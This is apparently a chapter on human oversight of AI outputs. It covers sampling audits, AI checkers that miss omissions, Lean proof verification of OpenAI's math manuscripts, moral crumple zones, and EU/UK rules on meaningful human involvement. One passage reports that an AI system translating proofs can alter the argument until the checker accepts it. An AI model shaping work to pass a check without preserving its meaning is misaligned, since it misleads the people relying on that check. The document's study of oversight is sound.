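Reviewing 10,000 summaries at six minutes each would take 1,000 hours. If the firm has only 200 hours, it should spend them where each hour gains the most, not on the first 2,000 in the queue. Suppose the client will base its purchase on 1,000 summaries and use the other 9,000 as an index. Reviewing those 1,000 takes 100 hours and gains about £30,000.

Reviewing all the others would lose money, but the firm still needs to test its estimate of a 2 per cent error rate. It can use the remaining 100 hours to check a random sample of 300 of the 9,000 summaries, at 20 minutes each. If 1 per cent of the summaries were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So if the firm finds no errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the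 number of items checked gives a quick estimate of this limit. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

If no summary in the sample was wrong, the firm could expect at most about 90 wrong summaries among the 9,000. At £500 each, those would cost £45,000, while reviewing all 9,000 would cost £180,000 in lawyers' time.

This assumes that the checkers find every error in the sample. If they caught only 60 per cent, 300 clean checks would put the error rate below about 1.7 per cent, so it makes sense to spend 20 minutes on each check instead of six. A random sample can also miss a fault that affects a small group. If the software misreads half of the client's 100 Scottish leases, 50 of the 9,000 summaries will be wrong, and the sample has nearly a one in five chance of containing none of them. If the firm suspects that Scottish leases are different, it should sample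 them separately.

### Two readers with the same blind spot

The firm might also give the most important summaries to a second lawyer. If their misses were independent, the catch rate would rise from 60 to 84 per cent, a gain of 24 percentage points. But an error that is hard for one lawyer to find is usually hard for another. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each lawyer catches 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones. Each still catches 60 per cent overall. Together they catch 99 per cent of the easy errors and 51 per cent of the hard ones, or 75 per cent in all, so the second lawyer adds 15 points instead of 24.

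More generally, a second reviewer as good as the first adds

*d*(1 − *d*) − *V*,

where *V* is the variance of the catch rate from one error to another (0.09 in the example). With the other numbers from the lease example, independent second reviews pay for themselves once a missed error costs about £6,000. With easy and hard errors, the figure is about £10,000.

Omissions are an extreme case, because two lawyers who read only the summary will probably both miss a break clause that it leaves out. Software that catches errors the lawyer misses can therefore be more useful than software that catches more errors overall but misses the same ones as the lawyer.

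### Why a model's own confidence is a risky filter

If a model's confidence is well calibrated, lawyers can save time by asking it to rate its confidence in each summary and reading only those with the lowest ratings. Well calibrated means that about 90 per cent of the answers the model gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes calibration as an unsolved problem for open-ended scientific reasoning. It contrasts this with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and reports its confidence in each aspect of a prediction.

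Suppose 200 of the 10,000 summaries are wrong, and lawyers review the 1,000 with the lowest confidence. If those include 150 of the errors, lawyers who catch 60 per cent of the errors they review will correct 90. If the model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 1,000 will include about 20 errors, and lawyers will correct about 12. In the second case, the firm might wrongly conclude that the tool was excellent, because lawyers corrected only about one in a hundred of the summaries the model was least sure of.

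A model's reported confidence is least useful for the errors that reviewers most need help finding. Skipping a page of the lease, for example, won't necessarily lower the model's confidence in its summary. A new version of the model may also report confidence differently, so an old cut-off may no longer work. A firm that still wants to use confidence should include high-confidence summaries in its random checks, because otherwise it won't know how many of them are wrong.

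### A score that decided how many radiologists looked

A large Swedish trial shows that software can decide well how much human review each case needs, if someone tests it against later outcomes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every scan in the group without AI. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score, and most scans then went to one radiologist and the riskiest to two.

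Radiologists using AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown 44 per cent fewer readings with AI. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Using the software therefore worked better than spreading human attention evenly, although the trial can't show how much the scores contributed, because the software also helped the radiologists read the scans. The result is consistent with the earlier experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even veteran radiologists. Researchers planted the wrong suggestions in that experiment, whereas the software in the Swedish trial made its own mistakes at their natural rate.

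An office copying this approach would lack two of the trial's advantages. A radiologist read every scan, however low its score, so the software never cleared a woman by itself. Missed cancers also tend to be discovered later, when a patient develops symptoms, so researchers could count them. An error in a lease summary may never be discovered, and without audits a firm wouldn't know whether its scores were flagging the right summaries for lawyers to check.

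### Checking 722 mathematics papers

Mathematics has software that can check an argument completely. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. At an optimistic rate of one manuscript per working day, a mathematician would need nearly three years to check them all.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), none of the three came with code for Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. About 45 per cent of the 722 manuscripts came with such code.

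To use Lean, an author writes the statement of a theorem and then its proof as code. A program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before it, so a proof broken by a sign error won't pass. The kernel checks the last page as strictly as the first, which makes it a better reviewer than any person for this part of the work.

The kernel can't check whether the code states the theorem that the paper claims to prove. The Xena post, from a blog about Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no three positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Someone stating the theorem in two lines of Lean could easily write "natural numbers" where it needs positive ones. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the resulting statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any attempted proof.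 A slip that made a theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because a proof of the wrong statement could then pass.

People therefore need to compare the formal statement with the paper. For about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" would think that a computer had checked the conjecture itself.

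Comparing the statements can take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code. To know what the computer proved, a reader must check the definitions in about 5,600 of those lines. That is far less work than reading the whole proof, but one blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of one important family of groups.

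### Three more questions for the software

The Xena post lists four questions to ask about Lean code, particularly if AI wrote it: whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only accepted axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts it. Checking with a second kernel guards against bugs in the first, such as the one in Lean's kernel that its developers described in August. Software can answer the last three questions, though not always on an ordinary computer. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code exhausted the memory of the author's machine. The author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided access to a computer with 96 processor cores.

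The author expected OpenAI's code to pass these tests, but noted in November that people hadn't yet run all of them on many of the papers. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website checked 26 of its own Lean files using the same four questions. Six kernels accepted every file and the proofs were correct, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

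Even when the formal statement matches the written theorem, that doesn't show that the written proof is right. An AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026). They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to its written proof. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem. But a mathematician who borrows a step from the written proof may be relying on a step that no computer has checked.

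Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that this problem is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a question no program can always answer. Nobody can therefore build a translator that never needs checking. Software could still translate most ordinary papers faithfully, because the result is about all possible texts.

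DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to the whole approach, calling OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue, as they did with Alan Perlis nearly fifty years ago, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using its proof. They add that human attention is too scarce to absorb 722 manuscripts at once. The objection is weak against the claim that a checked theorem is true, because the kernel checks the proof without human attention, but it is stronger against treating the theorem as understood. Thang Luong, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind and is far more enthusiastic, also expects "proof indigestion" and wants automated checking to become standard.

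### AI models as checkers

Software can confirm that a quoted clause appears in a lease or that the rents add up, but nobody can write a program that proves a summary of the lease is fair. The usual substitute is an AI checker, a model that reads the source and the draft and flags problems. Unlike a proof assistant's kernel, an AI checker can miss real problems and flag passages that are correct.

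Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables. One copy of the model searched for errors and a second tried to remove false alarms. The researchers examined 316 flagged mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83.2 per cent. Most were minor, but all had passed peer review. To measure what share of errors the checker catches, they planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60 per cent of them.

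The 83.2 per cent figure is the share of the checker's flags that were right. It doesn't mean that the checker wrongly flags 16.8 per cent of sound work. The share depends heavily on how common errors are, and they were common in these papers, where the checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes each. In the lease example, only 2 per cent of summaries are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of those errors and wrongly objects to 1 per cent of sound summaries would raise 12 correct objections and about 10 false ones in every 1,000 summaries. Only 55 per cent of the objections would be right, despite the low false-alarm rate.

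Other models have done much worse. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open-weight models review papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Fifty-five of the papers contained a total of 145 planted errors. The models found 12.1 per cent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2 per cent when told to cross-check claims. Half of the reviews written without access to a paper's figures described figures anyway. Without the figures, both models gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10 to every group of papers, including clear rejections that human reviewers had scored 3.4. Those scores would have been almost useless to an editor choosing which papers needed a closer look.

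Both models are well behind today's best, so their low catch rates are weak evidence of what a current model would find. The doubling from a small change of instructions is more likely to remain relevant. Changing the reviewing models' instructions also changed the error count in the study of AI scribes.

### Finding what isn't there

Some of the researchers behind that study tested whether AI checkers can notice what a clinical note leaves out (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*). They repaired notes to match the transcripts, then made flawed copies, removing a fact from 293 and adding or altering one in 202. AI checkers then scored each repaired note and its flawed copy. A checker that guessed would score the flawed copy lower half the time.

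Across eight designs, checkers gave the lower score to the copy with added or altered content 79 to 94 per cent of the time. For copies with omissions, the range was 50 to 63 per cent. When a checker saw only one note, as it would in a clinic, no design reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than perfect ones. Rewording the instructions didn't fix this, and neither did taking a vote among several answers, because the answers missed the same omissions.

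Changing the task did help. The researchers had the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. This gives the checker specific facts to search for. The researchers tried two versions of this method.

| Checker | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Sound notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps for listing and checking facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
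| One prompt that does both | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The better choice depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose 2 per cent of notes have an omission, each missed omission costs £5,000, and software automatically changes every flagged note, with each wrong change costing £1,000. The single prompt then saves about £12 per note by catching more omissions, but its extra false alarms cost about £34 per note. If a flag instead sends the note to a person to decide, at £20 per review, the extra false alarms cost only about 70p per note and the single prompt is better.

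Even the better checker missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions, and both versions failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. The test was also stricter than ordinary practice, since a doctor can reasonably leave some facts out. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. If that holds more widely, people and AI checkers miss partly different errors, and combining them would help more than adding a second checker of the same kind.

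### Judging what has no answer key

A checker could in principle find a missing fact in the transcript, but some reviewers have to judge whether a plan is worth carrying out, and no document can settle that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this kind of judgment with proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test keeps 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

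Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best model in August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. The margin of error for each model was about ten percentage points, so even the best model's result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 agreed 69 per cent of the time on 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions. The labels record which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which turned out better.

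In the same test, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The test had too few pairs to rank the models, but the scores give little sign that skill at other work carries over to judging research plans. This may be because developers can train models on tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while only people can mark research plans, and they often disagree.

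### What to hand over

Software can take over a check completely when someone can define the right answer in advance and a program can test for it. Other checks need a person to make the decision, even if an AI checker does some of the searching.

| Check | Software's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Does the proof follow from the axioms? | All of it | None |
| Does the formal statement match the paper's claim? | Lists the definitions it relies on | Reads and compares them |
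| Does the cited source exist and contain the quotation? | Searches and compares the text | Looks into anything it can't find |
| Does the source support the claim? | Finds the passage and flags doubts | Reads the passage and decides |
| Has the draft left out anything important? | Lists the source's facts and flags gaps | Reads the source for important outputs |
| Is this the right measure, plan or question? | Sets out alternatives | Chooses |

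For checks that need both people and software, it matters whether the organisation uses software to add human reviews or to remove them. Suppose the 200 wrong lease summaries out of 10,000 all leave out something important, and the single-prompt checker works as well on leases as it did on clinical notes. It will flag about 680 summaries, and about 74 of those (11 per cent) will be wrong. That is more than five times the overall error rate, so the lawyers should read the flagged summaries first.

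About 126 of the other 9,320 summaries, or 1.4 per cent, will still be wrong. In the first lease example, where a missed error costs £5,000, review saves more than it costs whenever more than about 1 per cent of summaries are wrong. The firm should therefore keep reviewing the important summaries that the checker didn't flag. It can leave the unflagged index entries to random checks, in which a lawyer reads the whole lease and may find a kind of error that the software wasn't set up to detect.

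## Who answers for a reviewed output

Suppose a lease summary that no lawyer read leaves out a break clause, and the client loses money when the tenant ends the lease early. The client can complain to the law firm, which chose to send the summary unread. If a lawyer had signed it, the firm's partners might blame that lawyer for the mistake. Whether that would be fair depends on what the signature meant.

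### Three meanings of a signature

A signature can mean that someone checked the output, had power over the result, or will take the blame if it is wrong. Often these are not all true of one person, though people who rely on a signed document tend to assume they are. The director who signed for the school buses could have chosen another firm, but the software's comparison covered only three of the thirty bids. The EDPS points out that the external advisory group for Ofqual's 2020 grading algorithm had no power to change how Ofqual applied it. A junior lawyer with 300 summaries to sign by Friday has little time to check them and can't move the deadline, but will be the first person the partners ask about an error.

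An organisation can avoid this confusion by asking for separate statements about checking, release and responsibility. The checker can write "I compared this summary with all 42 pages of the lease" instead of "reviewed and approved", so that someone can test the claim. A manager can then sign to release the summary, and the firm can tell the client that the firm itself is responsible for errors.

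### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. People are normally responsible for what they can foresee and control. The maker of an ordinary machine can foresee how it will behave and so answers for its faults, while an operator who ignores the instructions answers for the consequences. But a machine that keeps learning in use may follow rules that nobody wrote. Matthias concluded that if neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what it does, neither is responsible in the usual sense, and society must either give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

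Nobody can predict a language model's individual mistakes, even though many models don't learn while people use them. The resulting gap in responsibility is still smaller than it looks. Nevada's unemployment agency can't foresee which drafts will cite the wrong law, but its contract with Google allows for one wrong decision in ten. The agency therefore knows that some drafts will be wrong, and it decides whether to run the tool and how closely to check it. Courts can also make a company pay for harm without finding anyone at fault, as they do with some defective products.

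*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes "meaningful human control" as a response to the gap. Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026) summarises a version by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven with two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility. Anyone can trace a Nevada ruling to the referee who signed it, but that meets the second condition only if the referee understood what the tool tends to get wrong.

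### The moral crumple zone

A person put in charge of a machine can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

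In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

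The driver was inattentive and so was partly at fault. But Uber had decided how many people would watch the road and what the brakes would do if no one intervened, and people are bad at monitoring a system that rarely requires them to act. A reviewer can be in a similar position. If a manager allows 15 seconds per draft and a bad one gets through, the log will show the reviewer's click but probably not the manager's time limit.

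### Ben Green's argument

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that rules requiring oversight can make this worse. Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require officials to keep the discretion to override an algorithm or to be meaningfully involved. Green first objects that people can't reliably do what these policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and correcting its biases.

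The second objection is that if people can't correct a faulty tool, a rule requiring a person to oversee it gives false reassurance. An agency can use the person's presence to defend a tool that it would otherwise have had to improve or abandon, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. The rule then helps legitimise the tool without protecting the people the tool affects.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Before using the tool on a live appeal, Nevada would have to test how many wrong drafts the referees catch.

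Defenders of individual review can reply that catching errors isn't a reviewer's only job. Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, whose 2023 paper Crick also summarises, list several others, including justifying a decision, being accountable for it, and slowing the process down. A claimant may reasonably want a person to hear their case even if that person is no more accurate than the software. These are good reasons to involve a person, but they don't show that review makes decisions safer, and an agency shouldn't claim that it does.

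Another reply is that approval in advance can't deal with facts that nobody anticipated. A referee may learn at a hearing that the claimant was in hospital when a deadline passed, and tests on old appeals would not have revealed that. Green's proposal also causes delay. If the evidence takes two years to collect, claimants spend two more years with the existing process, which may be slow and inaccurate too.

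These replies support keeping individual review but don't provide the evidence Green demands that it works. The experiments on reviewers mostly support Green's first objection, although they also include cases where people improved on an AI that had failed badly. An agency can gather the evidence through seeded errors and audits while still letting a referee hear about the hospital.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

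The EU's AI Act divides oversight duties between the provider that develops a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

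The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But the rule doesn't require that the second person be unaware of the first one's verdict. EU or national law can also waive the rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, and a false match by one of those authorities could lead to someone being detained.

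Under the July 2026 amendments, these duties take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification and public benefits. They take effect on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover.

McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says who the person overseeing a system is, or exactly how companies should comply. The complaint about the person is only partly fair, since Article 26 requires the deployer to choose someone. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or a catch rate, so a company could train a reviewer, give them authority on paper and still send them too many cases.

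### Uber and its drivers

Under the older Article 22 of the GDPR, courts and regulators have already had to decide when a human review is real. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a Dutch consultation paper, quotes European guidelines under which an organisation can't avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement".

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that specialist staff had investigated the fraud signals and that two of them had to agree before it dismissed a driver. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained the staff's qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers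 before closing their accounts.

Agreement between two people was therefore not enough by itself. The judgment also shows that a company may lose if it can't prove what its reviewers did, however carefully the staff may have investigated.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate case, which began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, reports that software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that Uber had committed two breaches by making fully automated decisions and failing to tell the drivers about them. The authority says the violations have stopped. Uber is appealing the fine, and says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a decision.

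Hennis argues that a company can make its software supplier responsible for testing and documentation, but can't outsource the duty to have someone who can overturn the result. This holds when a company uses bought software to make its own decisions. But suppliers can also be responsible for decisions, since the SCHUFA judgment treated a credit agency's score as a decision in itself.

### Meaningful involvement in British law

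The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision is now "solely automated" if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Organisations have more freedom to make such decisions than before, but if the effects are significant they must tell the person and let them respond, contest the decision and have a human look at it.

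The regulator's draft guidance, in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), describes what a person should do for their involvement to count:

- review the decision early enough to affect the outcome,
- have the ability to influence it,
- have the discretion and authority to change it,
- have suitable training in the system's logic, limits and risks, and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

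They should do this every time, and the organisation should record how they did it. Spot checks aren't enough, because decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated. The law firm can sample its index of leases, but a benefits office that reads 100 of 1,000 AI refusals has still made the other 900 without human review.

*Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the ICO examined thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using them to make solely automated ones. In one case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review everyone, but studies the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. The same recruitment round can therefore include human decisions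 about some candidates and solely automated ones about others.

Under the British law, a rejected red candidate has a right to human intervention because nobody properly reviewed their application. If the manager had reviewed it properly and made a mistake, the decision wouldn't be solely automated and that right wouldn't apply. This distinction is hard to justify because even reviewers who try hard miss many errors. An employer can avoid the problem by offering every candidate the same appeal.

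The test for meaningful involvement may also change. *Rights of the data subject*, a chapter of the UK GDPR, lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, specify cases in which human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, a single regulator and prior approval for some high-risk systems. It says the mere presence of a "human in the loop" isn't enough. According to Crick, the committee argues that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. This standard is demanding, since even the physicians who judged heart sounds on their own first often abandoned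 correct answers after seeing the AI's. The government had two months to respond, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

### The signer, the employer and the developer

Lawyers' duties fall heavily on the person who signs. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its law and facts. Judges can therefore punish false citations without establishing whether AI wrote them. Rule 11 also makes the law firm jointly responsible unless there are exceptional circumstances. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the English High Court likewise said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical measures to stop lawyers from misusing AI. The chatbot's developer is usually not involved in such cases.

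That is reasonable for a citation, because the lawyer can look up the case without knowing how the chatbot works. Outputs can be harder to check in medicine. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American licensing bodies, said in 2024 that physicians who follow an AI recommendation should be able to give a rationale for it. A physician can do this for a drug dose by checking the patient's weight and kidney function. If software finds a pattern in a scan that no person can see, the physician can't check the pattern and has to rely on the hospital's choice of software and the developer's tests.

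Hospitals usually have to compensate patients for the negligence of doctors they employ, so compensation doesn't depend on what one doctor can pay. Developers may also become easier to sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and some loss of data, so someone injured by defective diagnostic software may have a claim. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as wrongly losing unemployment benefit.

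Doctors, clinics and developers should each answer for the errors they could have prevented. In the case of the scribes that recorded physical examinations during phone calls, a doctor who deletes the false heading corrects one note, a clinic may be able to turn that section off for all its phone calls, and the developer can turn it off for every customer. The developer has less reason to make that change, which is the easiest and most effective correction, if only the doctor risks punishment. But if the developer alone is at risk, the doctor has less reason to read the note.

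Contracts can disrupt this division of responsibility. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to identify the risks. It wants due diligence duties across the whole supply chain, based on each party's role and the severity of the risk. Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* that the ICO has warned companies that they remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously.

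### What the file should hold

Nobody can divide responsibility fairly without knowing what happened. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data to the action and its effects. For one reviewed output, a record of this chain could hold the following.

| Item | What to keep | What it helps to establish |
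|---|---|---|
| Original output | The full draft, before anyone edited it | Whether the software introduced the error |
| Model version | The model, its settings and the instructions it received | Whether an update or a badly written instruction caused it |
| Sources | The documents the software used and those the reviewer saw | Whether the reviewer could have found it |
| Changes | Every edit, with its author and time | Whether a person introduced it |
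| Reviewer | Name, role, training and authority | Whether the employer chose someone suitable |
| Reasons | The provisional decision, the final one and the evidence for each | Whether the reviewer considered the case |
| Time spent | Time on the case, and the number of cases that day | Whether the reviewer had a realistic chance |

Suppose the city office refuses someone rent support because the draft gives their monthly income as £2,900, when the payslip shows £1,900. If the reviewer had the payslip on screen and 25 minutes to check it, they bear much of the responsibility. If the screen showed only the figure the software had extracted, whoever designed it is answerable for giving the reviewer nothing to check that figure against. If the reviewer had 60 cases that day, the manager who set the caseload must explain it. If the same misreading appears in 40 files from the week after a model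 update, the supplier and the tool manager must also explain the error.

A file that records only the reviewer's actions would create a moral crumple zone of its own, because all the evidence about an error would point to the reviewer. The file should therefore also record the reviewer's caseload, any known faults in the tool, and whether managers had told the reviewer about them. Recording the reviewer's name can also help other applicants. The ICO recommends a process for re-reviewing or overturning decisions in case a reviewer has gone rogue, and an office can do that only if it can find all of that reviewer's cases.

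The file contains private information about applicants and staff, so the office should limit who can open it. It should also delete the file eventually, but not while someone can still challenge the decision. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be shorter than the time people have to bring a challenge.

### The person on the receiving end

A complete file doesn't help an applicant who doesn't know that software was involved. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* reports that some employers' privacy information wasn't specific or visible enough to tell candidates about automated decisions. Notice of the software's role therefore belongs in the decision letter, where the applicant will see it. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers of systems listed in Annex III will have to tell people when those systems make, or help make, decisions about them.

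The applicant also needs an explanation specific enough to dispute. They can quickly find the mistake if they are told "We refused your application because your March payslip shows an income of £2,900", but not if they are told only "We use automated tools to assess eligibility". In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO asks for this kind of detail about solely automated decisions, including which factors contributed and whether data from another organisation influenced the result. Article 86 of the AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision in many high-risk cases, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful.

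The ICO says the person who reconsiders an automated decision needs the original facts, any new evidence from the applicant, and the authority to change the result. An appeal against a reviewed decision should meet the same standard. A different official should hear the appeal, and should be free to reach a different answer without having to prove that the first reviewer was careless. They should also start from the payslip, because if they start from the refusal letter or a new AI summary of the file, they may repeat the original misreading.

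UK organisations normally have to act on such a challenge within one month, and can take two more if it is complex. That is a long time for someone who can't pay the rent, so a housing office should hear urgent cases first or keep paying while it decides.

An office can also use appeals to check its tool. The ICO notes that frequent reversals may be a sign of problems with the system. Few reversals aren't a sign that it works, because most people may not appeal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, ten of the people wrongly refused appeal, and eight of them win. If the office counted only reversals, it would put its error rate at 0.8 per cent when the real rate was 10 per cent, and 92 people would still be without support they were entitled to.

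After a successful appeal, the office should search for other files with the same fault and reopen them without waiting for those applicants to complain. It also has to correct the record. Article 19 of the GDPR, which has a counterpart in British law, requires an organisation that corrects someone's personal data to tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the office sent the £2,900 figure to the applicant's landlord and the tax authority, both need the right one. The office should keep the original draft in its restricted file, marked as wrong, so an investigator can still see where the figure came from.
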